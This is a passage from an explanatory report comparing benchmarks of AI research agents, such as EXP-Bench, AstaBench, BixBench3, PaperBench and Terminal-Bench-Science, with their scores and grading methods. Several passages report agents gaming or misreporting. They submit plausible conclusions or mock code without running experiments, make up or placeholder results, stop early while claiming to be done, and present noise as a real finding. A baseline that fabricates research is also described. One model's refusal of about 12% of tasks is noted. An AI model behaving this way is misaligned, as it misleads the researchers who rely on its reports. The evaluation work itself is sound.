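The programming tasks have a similar gap between code that runs and code that is right. Gemini 3 Pro's code ran without errors 98.85% of the time but passed all five tests on only 36.64% of problems. In one problem, the program had to calculate a volume of space for a study of gravitational waves. OpenAI's o4-mini roughly approximated the distance by adding up values at widely spaced points. The volume of a thin shell of space depends on the square of its distance, so a distance 5% too large makes the shell about 10% too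 large. GPT-4.1 used a method that adjusts the spacing automatically and got an accurate result. Some failures may also come from faulty tests, as they did on SciCode.

In a laboratory task on immunotherapy for lung cancer, o4-mini replaced a series of blood samples with a single one. Each step of its plan was a real laboratory procedure, but the plan could not have shown how the patients' immune cells changed over time.

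The scores for ideas are harder to interpret. GPT-5 scored 76.08 for novelty but only 18.87 for feasibility, and the Shanghai team concludes that models propose new directions without working out how to pursue them. The team may be right, and it lists specific omissions, such as ideas that need data but include no plan for getting it. But half of the feasibility score measures how closely the proposed steps match an expert's template. A workable plan that took an unusual route would score badly, so originality can lower the feasibility score while raising the novelty score.

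SGI-Bench was still in use in August 2026, when *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) included it among the tests for a new scientific model.

### The case for question tests

GPQA is simpler than LifeSciBench and SGI-Bench. Grading its answers takes no expert or model judge, and the test is cheap to run. At the prices and token counts that Vals AI lists, one pass through GPQA Diamond with Gemini 3.1 Pro costs at most about $18, while one run of SciCode with Claude Opus 4.1 cost $625. Epoch AI chose GPQA as one of its first benchmarks partly because it was convenient to run, and it runs most models on the test 16 times to average out chance.

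The results are repeatable only if the settings stay the same. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an advertised score of 65% on Diamond, but Epoch AI's 16 runs averaged 55%, a gap Epoch attributes to differences in settings. In *The Metanym Game* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro got 82 of 198 questions right because a limit on the length of replies made 103 of its replies unreadable to the grader. It got 82 of the other 95 right. Faults like these are fairly easy to find and fix, because each question has one expected letter as its answer.

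Question tests also measure understanding of a field, which research requires. The non-experts who scored 34% had the web and plenty of time, so access to information did not make up for their lack of that understanding. A model that failed most of GPQA would be a poor choice to interpret a chemistry or biology experiment, however well it wrote code.

Epoch AI adds that reasoning tests can help explain why AI systems fail at complete real-world tasks, just as ScienceAgentBench's separate tasks make faults easier to locate. High scores can also help explain these failures, although it is not yet known whether they track research performance. If a model that scores 95% on GPQA fails at a chemistry project, a lack of graduate-level knowledge is no longer the most likely explanation.

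## EXP-Bench: scores on parts of an experiment and on complete experiments

On SGI-Bench's deep research tasks, models often got most of their steps right but still reached a wrong answer. EXP-Bench allows a closer look at this problem because it grades each attempt on both the parts of the experiment and the complete experiment. All its experiments are in AI research, so an agent can run them entirely on a computer.

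### From a published paper to a task

Kon, Liu and colleagues (2025) drew the 461 tasks in *EXP-Bench* from 51 papers presented in 2024 at NeurIPS and ICLR, two leading AI conferences. They looked for papers with many citations and popular public code. A language model extracted research questions from each paper, with an outline of the method and the published result for each question. An AI agent was given the result and searched the paper's code for the scripts that had produced it. The pipeline ran those scripts in a clean environment and, if they failed, had the agent search again. It then turned the working scripts into a list of requirements for a correct implementation. A person made a brief final check against the paper.

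The agent receives the question, an outline of the method and the paper's code with the relevant scripts removed. A task might be to compare two ways of training a game-playing program. The agent must decide what to vary and what to hold constant, write the missing code, run the experiment and state a conclusion. Kon and colleagues gave each agent four graphics processors and at most 40 minutes per task, which is short for an AI experiment.

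Like ScienceAgentBench, EXP-Bench takes its questions and its standard of success from published research. But in EXP-Bench the agent plans the experiment in more detail and must report its findings, some of which the grader checks.

### Four scores for each attempt

A model judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, first searches the agent's logs for cheating, such as opening the original paper, retrieving the removed scripts from the code's history, or using made-up data. It then compares the attempt with the reference solution and gives three scores:

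- Design is the share of the required experimental choices that the agent made correctly.
- Implementation is the share of the required components that its code contains.
- Conclusion measures whether its answer matches the published one.

The fourth score, execution, measures whether the agent's code runs in a clean environment and produces the expected outputs. Running the code takes a long time, so Kon and colleagues checked execution for only some attempts. An experiment counts as complete if the design, implementation and conclusion are fully correct and the code runs.

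The table gives results for all seven combinations of model and harness. The IterativeAgent harness is set up to discourage agents from stopping early.

| Model and harness | Design | Implementation | Execution | Conclusion | Complete experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, OpenHands | 18.4% | 20.3% | 15.0% | 21.0% | 0.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenHands | 16.0% | 35.0% | 33.2% | 13.4% | 0.4% |
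| Amazon Nova Pro, OpenHands | 18.2% | 19.5% | 26.8% | 15.7% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, OpenHands | 20.6% | 26.2% | 9.3% | 13.8% | 0% |
| DeepSeek R1, OpenHands | 6.8% | 10.0% | 0.7% | 2.4% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, IterativeAgent | 6.4% | 20.6% | 25.2% | 2.2% | 0% |
| Amazon Nova Pro, IterativeAgent | 0.1% | 10.0% | 18.1% | 0.3% | 0% |

Kon and colleagues report scores of 20–35% on single aspects of an experiment, such as design or implementation, and 0.5% on complete, executable experiments. These are the best figures from three different models. The 0.5% is about two of the 420 attempts by o3-mini that went through the execution check, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 0.4% is one experiment out of 235.

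The most common implementation fault, at 39.7%, was omitting an essential component, such as a technique the method depended on. Many programs failed to run because a software package was missing or a file was in the wrong place. Some of the lost points are more debatable, because the judge could mark an agent down for adding something the original researchers had not used, such as an extra type of neural network, even though another researcher might consider it sensible.

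These scores are now outdated, since all the models are from 2024 or early 2025. The version that Kon, Ding and colleagues (2026) presented at ICLR gives the same main figures, and nobody seems to have published a run of the full benchmark with a current model. *PersonaScienceBench* (2026) reuses the tasks but scores only the design. Results on a different test, *ARE-bench* (2026), suggest that agents have improved since then. Its agents carry out 75 real research requests in researchers' own project folders, and a task counts as a success only if the agent meets every requirement. GPT-6.1-Sol succeeded in 66.2% of its runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 56.9%, while the other five models were below 40%.

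### The arithmetic of chained steps

The calculation for four-step chains in the previous section also works for longer projects whose stages differ in difficulty. Suppose a project has n stages and succeeds only if every stage does. Let p₁ be the probability that the first stage succeeds, p₂ the probability for the second, and so on. If the stages succeed or fail independently of each other, the probability that the whole project succeeds is

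P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

The drug-toxicity project in the first section had eight stages, from choosing a question to reporting the answer. An agent that gets each stage right 90% of the time would complete 0.9⁸, or 43%, of such projects. At 99% per stage, it would complete 92%.

This assumes that every error is final, but researchers catch many of their own mistakes. If an agent notices and fixes an error with probability r, a stage can succeed in two ways. The agent gets it right at once, with probability p, or gets it wrong and repairs it, with probability (1 − p)r. The stage's chance of success becomes

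p + (1 − p)r.

With p at 90% and r at 50%, each stage succeeds 95% of the time and the eight-stage project succeeds 66% of the time. If the agent catches and fixes nine errors in ten, each stage succeeds 99% of the time and the project's success rate goes back up to 92%. An agent that makes a mistake in one stage out of ten can therefore do as well as one that makes a mistake in one out of a hundred, if it checks its work well.

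*AgencyBench* (2026), a test of long computer tasks, gives a rough idea of r. GPT-5.2 completed 28.1% of the tasks at first and 53.1% after one round of feedback from a simulated user, so it repaired about 35% of its failures. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 21.9% to 40.6%, repairing about 24%. These figures are for whole tasks, and the feedback helped the agents find their mistakes. An agent working alone would have to notice its mistakes itself, so its r could be much lower.

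### Comparing the arithmetic with results

o3-mini's four scores on EXP-Bench multiply to 0.12%, or about half an experiment out of 420, but it completed about two. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores multiply to 0.25%, or 0.6 experiments out of 235, and it completed one. The comparison is crude because the design and implementation scores include partial credit. An agent that makes half of the required choices in every task scores 50% for design without getting a single design fully right. The true probabilities of getting those stages fully right are therefore lower than the scores, so the true product is lower too.

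With so few successes, we can conclude little more than that the agents did no worse on whole experiments than their scores on the parts would predict. Weak performance on four stages is enough to explain the fall from 20–35% to 0.5%, so the fall does not show that agents also lack an ability to join the stages together. EXP-Bench also measures the parts during attempts at the whole, so an early mistake may already have lowered the later scores. An isolated benchmark usually supplies correct inputs for the stage it tests, so multiplying scores from such benchmarks could overestimate success on whole experiments.

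Grader errors also compound, as SciCode's defects did. EXP-Bench has 12,737 separately graded items, or about 28 per task. If the grader wrongly rejected 2% of correct items at random, a perfect agent would get full marks on only 57% of the tasks.

The corrected SciCode allows a better test of the product rule, because models succeed often enough to count. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 98.3% of subproblems. With about 4.5 subproblems per problem, the rule predicts that it would solve about 93% of whole problems, and it solved 92.2%. This close match is weak evidence for the rule, because GPT-5.6 Sol failed only five subproblems, each in a different problem, and almost any rule would fit so few failures.

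The rule does much worse for Claude Fable 5, which solved 89.5% of the subproblems in the test by Hu and colleagues. The rule predicts that the model would solve 61% of the problems, but it solved 81.2%. It failed about 30 subproblems, which would have caused it to fail about 25 problems if they had been scattered at random. It failed only 12, because the failed subproblems were concentrated in a few problems. Some of this clustering may occur because longer problems have more steps to fail. A model that misunderstands the physics in one step is also likely to misunderstand it in the next. When failures are correlated like this, the product rule underestimates how many complete problems a model will solve.

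### Step scores and complete projects in AstaBench

*AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, provides a similar comparison for longer projects. Its 11 benchmarks contain more than 2,400 problems, ranging from searching the literature to analysing data. Two of the benchmarks, E2E-Bench and E2E-Bench-Hard, cover a research project from end to end and have 40 test tasks each. In one task, the agent investigates whether prompts that work well for large language models also help smaller ones to classify text.

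A language model proposed the projects after reading highly cited papers, and experts discarded or repaired the infeasible ones. The agent receives a detailed description of the steps, so the tasks only weakly test its ability to come up with ideas and plans, as Bragg and colleagues acknowledge. It must build and run the experiment, analyse the results and submit a report with its code and data. A model judge checks these against a rubric that typically lists 10 to 15 required steps. The projects in the hard version are more elaborate because nobody simplified the original proposals.

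In *Qiushi Engine on AstaBench E2E-Bench-Hard* (September 2026), Li, Yang and colleagues reported a newer result for their own research system at Zhejiang University. The table shows the average share of steps the system completed and the share of tasks in which it completed every step.

| System and model | E2E-Bench, steps | E2E-Bench, whole tasks | Hard version, steps | Hard version, whole tasks |
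|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asta Panda, Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.5% | 0% | 68.2% | 3% |
| Asta CodeScientist, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 65.3% | 5% | 64.5% | 3% |
| Faker, GPT-4.1 | 39.2% | 0% | 25.4% | 0% |
| Qiushi Engine, DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | not reported | not reported | 81.6% | 10% |

Faker is a baseline that makes up its research. It costs less than three cents per task, compared with more than ten dollars for Asta Panda, yet gets credit for 39.2% of the steps on E2E-Bench. A step score of 40% can therefore mean that no research took place. Counting only tasks with every step completed removes this credit but leaves very little to measure, since a score of 3% on 40 tasks represents one completed task and 5% represents two.

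Bragg and colleagues explain the low completion rates with the product rule. An agent that completes each step 70% of the time would complete all of a ten-step task only 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, of the time. The rule also fits the newer result from Qiushi Engine quite well. The system completed 416 of 507 steps, or 82.1%, with an average of 12.7 steps per task. At that rate, the rule predicts that it would complete 8% of the tasks, and it completed four out of 40, or 10%. Its results are only roughly comparable with those of the older systems, because Li and colleagues used a newer model as judge and a person chose which of the system's modes to use for each task.

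The good fit doesn't prove that the steps were independent. Li and colleagues describe a task in which the system could not obtain a dataset and therefore also failed the steps for statistical testing and cross-validation. When one failure causes others, failures are concentrated in fewer tasks, so complete success is more common than the rule predicts. Differences in difficulty between steps have the opposite effect, and some steps were much harder than others. For example, the system fell short on repeated runs or statistical tests in 16 of the 40 tasks. If nine steps succeed 99% of the time and a tenth only 10% of the time, the average is about 90%, and applying the rule to that average predicts 35% complete success, but the actual rate would be 9%. In Qiushi Engine's results, the two effects may roughly cancel.

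The rule does help explain why completion rates can rise suddenly. At 12.7 steps per task, raising the success rate per step from 68% to 82% raises the predicted completion rate only from about 1% to 8%, but a similar rise from 82% to 95% would bring it to 52%. Scores on a benchmark that counts only complete projects can therefore barely change for a long time while agents steadily improve, and then rise sharply within a year.

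### Errors that do not matter and errors that nobody notices

Under this rule, one failed step fails the whole experiment, even if a scientist could fix it. Qiushi Engine failed one task partly because it had not documented a technique, which someone could fix in an afternoon. Missing repeated runs are more serious because the result might be due to chance, but a scientist who knew they were missing could still do them. Complete-success scores therefore understate how useful an agent's work could be to someone willing to finish it.

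Recovery depends on knowing what is missing. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of office work, includes a task in which an agent processes an expense claim in three programs. The agent entered one wrong date and never noticed, so it failed the task despite passing 80% of the checks. In the formula for recovery, r is zero for an error the agent doesn't notice, however good it is at fixing the mistakes it finds.

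Kon and colleagues found that agents could write plausible conclusions without a valid experiment, and that incorrect or mock implementations often ran without trouble. Agents in the OpenHands harness often gave plausible answers without running the experiment, which helped their scores for design and implementation.

An agent can get a complete score on a task even when its results have a serious problem. In one of the four tasks it completed, Qiushi Engine built a program to recognise emotions in dialogue and met all 12 requirements, including repeated runs and significance tests. But the program's F1 score, which runs from 0 for useless to 1 for perfect, varied between 0 and 0.066 depending on the random seed. The agent reported this variation as a genuine phenomenon. A researcher seeing such low scores would probably suspect a bug, or a model that had learned almost nothing, before drawing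 any conclusion about the method.

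## BixBench3 and PaperBench: reproducing a whole published study

Qiushi Engine's program for recognising emotions scored close to zero, and the agent had no earlier result that could have shown something was wrong. In a reproduction test, someone has already done the study and published an answer. The agent has to redo all the work between the question and the answer, sometimes starting from raw data.

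### BixBench3

Edison Scientific, a company that develops AI research agents, released BixBench3 in August 2026. *BixBench3* (Koch, Wassie and colleagues, 2026) describes 20 tasks based on published papers in computational biology. Each comes with 7 to 241 GB of raw data. The agent gets a machine with 32 processors and has up to 24 hours. An average attempt took 6.8 hours and cost $43.

One task comes from a study of worms that lack a gene called *tcer-1*. The agent receives sequencing data from normal worms and two mutant strains, with three samples of each. Some of the data cover messenger RNA, which indicates how active each gene is, and the rest cover small RNAs, which can silence genes. The agent must measure both kinds of RNA, identify which changed in the mutants, and look for genes whose small RNAs fell while their messenger RNA rose, or the reverse. It must produce 14 data files,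 which Koch and colleagues call artifacts.

The agent doesn't see the original paper, and a language model screens its requests for web access to keep the agent from finding the published results. But the agent's instructions are very detailed. For the *tcer-1* task, they name every main program and give the exact settings for trimming the messenger-RNA data. Koch and colleagues explain that an agent free to choose its own method could do valid work and still produce a table that didn't match the published one.

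A grading program compares each artifact with the published version on up to four measures and multiplies the results. For a table of gene activity, the first measure is an F1 score for the rows, which is twice the number of genes the two tables share divided by the sum of the two tables' gene counts. The second is the same score for the columns. The third is a concordance coefficient, which is 1 only if the values agree, so a table with every value doubled would lose points.

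Suppose the published table has 1,000 genes and nine samples, and the agent's table has 950 of those genes and all nine samples. The row score is 1,900/1,950, or 0.97, and the column score is 1. If the concordance is 0.85, the artifact scores 0.83, which is above the 0.80 needed to pass. If the agent had mislabelled one sample, the column score would drop to 0.89 and the artifact would fail with 0.74.

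The pass mark comes from biologists' ratings of 25 artifacts. The artifacts they judged to preserve the main meaning of the published version scored 0.80 on average, so some acceptable artifacts probably scored lower, and the grader would reject them.

A task's score is the share of its artifacts that pass. In August, GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average of 13 models, at 0.48, and the weakest model scored zero. By mid-October, three newer models had averages above 0.5 on the leaderboard in Edison Scientific's *BixBench3* (2026): Gemini 4 Argon (0.523), Claude Fable 5.1 (0.515) and Claude Opus 5.5 (0.502). As in EXP-Bench, these averages include credit for studies that an agent only partly reproduced.

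Across the original 13 models, tasks with over 100 GB of data averaged 0.10, compared with 0.37 for those under 50 GB. The effect of longer chains of analysis is less clear. Models passed 30% of the artifacts that came directly from raw data, 44% of those one step further on, and 24% of the rest. Errors accumulating along the chain cannot alone explain why the middle group has the highest pass rate. The groups contain different artifacts from different studies, which may explain some of this. A later analysis may also come out right despite small errors in the table it starts from.

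### How long attempts fail

Koch and colleagues had GPT-5.5 review each attempt and label its failures from a fixed list. Stopping early and repeating the same failed command were each about twice as common in the lowest-scoring quarter of attempts as overall. Incomplete data, made-up or placeholder results, and unsolved software installation problems were also more common there. GPT-5.5 had access to the grades when labeling, so low grades may have led it to label more failures in those attempts.

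In the *tcer-1* task, one failed installation can limit the agent's score to 29%. The agent has to install tinyRNA, the program that processes the small-RNA data. Four of the 14 artifacts depend directly on tinyRNA, and another six combine its results with the messenger-RNA data. If the installation fails, the agent can produce only the remaining four artifacts, even if it does everything else perfectly.

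The agent might diagnose the problem, keep running the same command until its time runs out, or stop and declare the task finished. It could also write a small-RNA table with the right row and column names and invented numbers. The grader would probably catch this, because the concordance would be close to zero. But a missing file also scores zero, so an agent that admits it couldn't finish gets the same score as one that makes up the data. The agent must submit a methods report disclosing any failed steps, but the report doesn't count towards the score.

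Many short tasks could not expose these failures. SciCode needs only common packages, so there is little to install, and ScienceAgentBench's ten-minute limit rules out long computations that a model might abandon. A model that builds on SciCode's gold solutions never has to decide what to do when an earlier step has failed.

Some of the other failures in BixBench3 can also show up in a short task. In a task on plant immunity, the instructions asked for column names such as `col0_tpm`. Claude Opus 5 used labels such as "Col-0" instead, and the grader treated the columns as missing. Formatting errors in this task and two others lowered Opus 5's average to 0.41, which put it in seventh place. Without those three tasks, it would have come second with 0.455, just behind GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.458. A scientist could fix the column names in a minute, but a program that expected the requested names would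 also have failed.

### PaperBench's tree of requirements

BixBench3 counts how many finished artifacts match. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), released by OpenAI, also gives credit for work along the way. It tests whether agents can replicate 20 papers from the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning. The agent receives the paper and some clarifications from its authors, but may not look at their code. It must write its own code and a script that runs all the experiments. The graders then run this script on a fresh machine so that they can tell new results from numbers the agent typed in.

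PaperBench breaks the replication of each paper into a tree of requirements, developed with one of the paper's authors. The root is the replication of the whole paper, and its branches are the main contributions. These divide further until an expert can check each requirement in under 15 minutes. The 20 trees have 8,316 of these final requirements, called leaves. A leaf may test whether the code looks correct, whether an experiment ran, or whether a result matches the paper. Each leaf scores 1 or 0, and each branch gets the weighted average of the scores below it.

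Here is a small invented tree for a paper whose new training method beats an older one.

| Branch and its weight | Leaf | Leaf's weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method (2) | Code for the new method is correct | 3 | 1 |
| Method (2) | Code uses the published settings | 1 | 0 |
| Main comparison (3) | Code for the comparison is correct | 1 | 1 |
| Main comparison (3) | The comparison ran | 1 | 1 |
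| Main comparison (3) | The new method wins, as published | 2 | 0 |
| Test with one component removed (1) | The test ran and matches the paper | 1 | 0 |

The method branch scores 3/4, or 75%. The main comparison scores 2/4, or 50%, and the last branch scores zero. The score for the whole paper is

(2 × 75% + 3 × 50% + 1 × 0%) / 6 = 50%.

This agent gets half marks without reproducing any results. Starace and colleagues give partial credit so that scores rise gradually as agents improve.

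### Checking the model judge

Grading one attempt by hand took experts tens of hours, so Starace and colleagues used OpenAI's o3-mini as a judge. It grades each leaf separately, using the paper, the full tree and the most relevant files, and costs about $66 per attempt.

Starace and colleagues tested the judge by comparing its decisions with human grades on partial replications of five papers. The judge agreed with the human grades on 83% of the leaves, compared with about half for random guessing, and had an F1 score of 0.83. The larger o1 model did only slightly better, with an F1 score of 0.84, and cost $830 per paper.

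The judge's wrong decisions don't necessarily cancel out, even over hundreds of requirements. Suppose an agent has met 20% of the requirements, all equally weighted, and the judge misjudges 17% of both the met and the unmet ones. The agent would score 0.2 × 83% + 0.8 × 17%, or about 30%, because the judge has many more unmet requirements to accept by mistake than met ones to reject. The real judge was probably stricter with poor attempts, since several models averaged under 5% on the benchmark. Still, a single agreement rate doesn't show whether the errors raise or lower the final score.

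Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) made a more direct check in *RECLAIM*. Their benchmark asks agents to reproduce one central result from each of 100 papers presented at NeurIPS in 2025. A model judge traces each reported number back to the run that produced it, and gives a score of zero if the agent copied the number from the paper. Three people graded all 396 attempts that got started, without seeing the judge's scores. The judge's verdicts on whether the agent had reproduced the result had an F1 score of 0.82 against theirs. However, *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that even advanced models make many mistakes when they judge individual requirements.

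### From 21% to 93% on PaperBench

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest in PaperBench's main test in 2025, with 21.0%, followed by o1 with 13.2%. Most of the models often stopped early, reporting that they had finished or had hit a problem they couldn't solve. o1's score rose to 24.4% in a different harness that prevented it from stopping early. In that harness, it scored 43.4% when only the code requirements counted. Across attempts, o1's code-only scores correlated only weakly (0.48) with its scores on the full benchmark, so a test of coding alone would have been a poor predictor of how well it replicated a paper.

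Starace and colleagues also recruited people who had, or were studying for, a machine-learning PhD. On three of the papers, the best of three human attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours of work, compared with 26.6% for o1. The model was ahead at first because it wrote a lot of code in the first hour, but it improved little after that.

These scores are now out of date. In August 2026, The Decoder reported that Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max had reached 93 on PaperBench in the company's own tests. But models still give up early. In RECLAIM, failed attempts used on average only 29% of the available computing time. RECLAIM tested four models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Muse Spark 1.2, so stronger models might persist for longer.

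### PaperBenchX

*PaperBenchX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026), released in October 2026 by the company UniPat AI, extends the idea to other sciences. It has 93 tasks in 12 areas, including antennas, optics, chemistry, biology and robotics. In each task, the agent must reproduce a key experiment from a published paper, usually in the field's specialist software. As in PaperBench, the graders rerun the agent's work from scratch and score only what the rerun produces. GPT-5.6 Sol judges the requirements that need scientific interpretation.

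The benchmark reports an average partial score and the share of tasks fully reproduced, meaning the agent scored more than 90%. It also divides the requirements into modelling (setting up the right experiment), execution (running it properly) and validation (showing that the results support the paper's claim). The table gives results for five of the ten models.

| Model | Partial score | Full reproductions | Modelling | Execution | Validation |
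|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.08% | 13.98% | 72.72% | 69.35% | 52.76% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 58.17% | 12.90% | 71.00% | 69.92% | 51.06% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.07% | 9.68% | 69.85% | 71.23% | 45.29% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 46.76% | 5.38% | 64.41% | 61.02% | 41.65% |
| HY3 | 27.53% | 2.15% | 36.83% | 40.59% | 19.67% |

GPT-6 Astra fully reproduced 13 of the 93 experiments, and 71 were not fully reproduced by any model. (Fable 5.1 refused about 12% of the tasks, and Claude Opus 5 attempted those in its place.) Qwen3.8-Max, which scored 93 on PaperBench, fully reproduced only five. The two tests differ in subject, software and judge, so the gap can't be attributed to any one cause, but success at replicating AI papers does not guarantee success in other sciences. Average partial scores also varied by field, from 34% for radio-frequency filters to 84% for computational materials science.

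Agents' performance dropped most at validation. Only 17% of attempts that earned at least 80% for both modelling and execution were full reproductions. This doesn't necessarily mean that agents are bad at analysing results, because a mistake in the model may lose only a few modelling points but make every later number wrong.

In one task, for example, the agent had to simulate a smartphone antenna with eight elements and show how well it worked at certain frequencies. GPT-6 Astra's simulation ran and reproduced several secondary results, but the antenna reflected the wrong amount of power at 3.45 GHz, one of the central measurements. GPT-6 Astra had recorded one critical length as a reference value without using it in the simulated antenna. The software therefore simulated the wrong antenna, but it still ran normally because the simulation itself worked correctly.

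The agent had the published values in the paper. A researcher who saw such a mismatch would normally go back through the model to find the cause. RECLAIM found a similar weakness. The most common agent error, in 63 of 400 attempts, was to write the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. An agent that doesn't check its work against published numbers when it has them is unlikely to notice its mistakes in new research, where there are none to check against.

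### The limits of a known answer

Reproduction tests don't require agents to choose a research question, and they leave agents little choice of method. BixBench3 leaves the least choice, because its grader requires the agent to follow the original analysis closely. Koch and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark doesn't test whether agents can decide which analyses are worth doing. PaperBenchX leaves more modelling decisions to the agent, but an expert has still picked a claim that the available software can test in the time allowed.

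Models may also have seen the published study in training. Four of BixBench3's 20 papers date from 2024 or earlier, and the code for almost all of PaperBench's papers is online. Starace and colleagues thought that the models of early 2025 were mostly unaffected but warned that later ones might be affected, so memorization may account for some of the rise to 93. Rerunning the agent's work prevents it from reporting a remembered number, but the agent could still write the program from memory.

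The published result may be wrong, or the paper may leave out something essential. Salunkhe and colleagues cite a researcher who tried to reproduce 255 machine-learning papers without the authors' code and succeeded with 162. PaperBenchX avoids impossible tasks by having an expert complete each one first. That makes the test fairer, but it removes the cases where the right conclusion is that the result can't be reproduced.

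A grader that rewards agreement with the published number can penalise better science. If a benchmark used GradientBoost's inflated leaderboard score as its target, an agent that reproduced the leak of test molecules would pass, while one that wrote the program correctly would score lower and fail.

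## Terminal-Bench-Science and FrontierPhysics: workflows taken from scientists' own work

In BixBench3 and PaperBenchX, an agent has to reach a published result. Two newer benchmarks, Terminal-Bench-Science and FrontierPhysics, use tasks that scientists write from their own projects, and the agent has to find the answer without a paper to follow.

### How a workflow becomes a test

Researchers at Stanford University lead Terminal-Bench-Science, which has 70 tasks from the life, physical, Earth, mathematical and engineering sciences. Each task begins with a scientist proposing a workflow from their own research. In its call for tasks, Terminal-Bench, the group behind the project, required outputs that a program can check, such as numerical results or generated files. It excluded open-ended work such as reviewing literature or generating hypotheses.

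If reviewers approve the proposal, the scientist builds the task, including its software environment and hidden tests. Trial runs then check that a reference solution passes and that an agent trying to cheat does not. Specialists review the science, and technical reviewers inspect the tests. Terminal-Bench approved 464 of the 920 proposals it received but accepted only 70 finished tasks.

Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench-Science* summarises a task that uses tissue samples from melanoma patients who had received a drug that blocks PD-1, a protein that restrains immune cells. (Snorkel AI helps to fund the benchmark.) The data record each cell's outline and the amounts of various proteins in it. The agent must identify each cell's type from its proteins and reconstruct the area that the tumour occupies. It then measures how far the immune cells are from the tumour's edge, and on which side, and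 compares patients who responded to the drug with those who did not.

Each step depends on the one before. Suppose an image contains 200 immune cells, and 60 of them (30%) are inside the tumour. An agent that mistakes a band of tumour cells for healthy tissue will draw the tumour's edge too far in, and might count only 40 (20%) inside. The program would run normally, and every later calculation could be correct for the wrong map. An isolated test of the last step would supply the right map, so this error could not occur.

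The scientist still chose the question, the data and the standard of success, and even the task's short summary lists its main stages. This is deliberate, because the benchmark's makers want agents to take over laborious technical work while scientists define questions, form hypotheses, and interpret, validate and report results. The tests grade files, so nobody checks what the agent says about its work.

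Some of the tasks are hardly workflows. Three are in formal mathematics, and one of these requires proving an inequality in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

### From 30% to 68%

In August 2026 each agent attempted every task three times. Claude Opus 5 did best, solving 30.0%. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 22.4% and Claude Fable 5 solved 21.4%, the reverse of their order on the original SciCode. The leaderboard that Snorkel AI reproduces was very different by late October, and the table shows eight of its 17 models.

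| Model | Released in 2026 | Attempts that solved the task | Cost of the evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | 68.1% | $4,997 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | 63.3% | $4,874 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September | 40.0% | $6,250 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 30.0% | $6,990 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July | 22.4% | $4,220 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 21.4% | $14,180 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 10 September | 15.7% | $386 |
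| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May | 10.5% | $5,840 |

GPT-6 Astra came out six weeks after Opus 5 and solved more than twice as many tasks, at less than a third of the cost per solved task. It did best in the mathematical sciences (80.4%) and worst in the physical (58.8%) and life sciences (59.6%).

OpenAI's launch table, reprinted by the software company Vellum, gives different scores for the same benchmark, with GPT-6 Astra at 64.6% and Fable 5.1 at 52.6%. Chance could explain the small difference between GPT-6 Astra's two scores, but probably not the gap between Fable 5.1's 52.6% and its 40.0% on the leaderboard. The 52.6% figure comes from Anthropic's own set-up. According to the website Tabbit, Opus 5 scored 29.0% and Fable 5 scored 24.7% with the same set-up. Both scores are close to the models' public ones, so the set-up does not raise every model's score by the same amount.

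Vellum says the benchmark tests whether a model can run a scientific investigation from start to finish. The benchmark's makers claim less, since they leave asking the questions and interpreting the results to people.

### A physics project from a short brief

*FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026), published in November, comes closer to an end-to-end test. Forty-two physicists wrote its 56 tasks from their own research projects, which had taken them about 270 days on average. The agent gets a brief like one a supervisor might give at the start of a project. Reviewers removed anything from the briefs that a competent researcher should know or be able to work out. The agent then has up to ten hours to search the literature, choose a method, do the research, and submit both numerical results and a paper.

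One task concerns a row of strontium atoms under a laser. The laser can push an atom into a highly excited state, called a Rydberg state, but an excited atom largely prevents its neighbours from being excited too. As the laser's frequency changes, the row goes from disorder to a regular pattern in which every other atom is excited. The agent must find the critical detuning, the laser setting at which this change occurs.

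The change is sharp only in long rows, but the agent's simulated apparatus holds at most three atoms. So the agent has to measure a few atoms, build a mathematical model from the measurements, use it to simulate longer rows, and extrapolate.

Two choices can easily go wrong. The simplest standard model treats the blocking between neighbours as perfect, which is too crude for these atoms, so the agent has to derive a correction. It also has to allow for the ends of the row. To compare rows of different lengths, the agent should multiply the strength of the pattern at the centre by

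sin(π/(L + 2))^(−1/8),

where L is the number of atoms. The more familiar rule, which ignores the ends, multiplies it by L^(1/8). Between 7 and 11 atoms, the correct factor grows by 4.6% and the familiar one by 5.8%. The agent finds the critical point by looking for where the rescaled curves for different lengths cross, so even this small difference can shift the answer.

### What counts as a pass

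Hidden tests first compare the agent's numbers with the physicist's. For the Rydberg task, they check the critical detuning and several intermediate results, including the change in the rescaling factor between 7 and 11 atoms. A judging agent, GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, then grades the paper, code and logs against a rubric the same physicist wrote.

Some of the rubric's criteria are *blockers*, which the agent must meet for its work to count as valid. One blocker in the Rydberg task covers the type of phase transition involved. An attempt passes only if it meets every blocker and passes every hidden test. The remaining criteria measure quality. Each has a weight w from 1 to 10 and earns a score s of 0, 1 or 2, and a passing attempt receives

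100 × Σ ws / (2 × Σ w).

In the Rydberg task, the mathematical model and the extrapolation each have a weight of 8, combining information from the literature has 5, and finding enough sources has 2. If these were the only quality criteria, a paper that scored 2, 1, 1 and 0 on them would get 100 × (16 + 8 + 5 + 0)/46, or 63, but it would get zero if one number in its results were wrong.

Each model attempted every task three times. The table gives results for seven of the 26 configurations.

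| Model | Attempts with all numbers correct | Attempts that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.8% | 27.4% |
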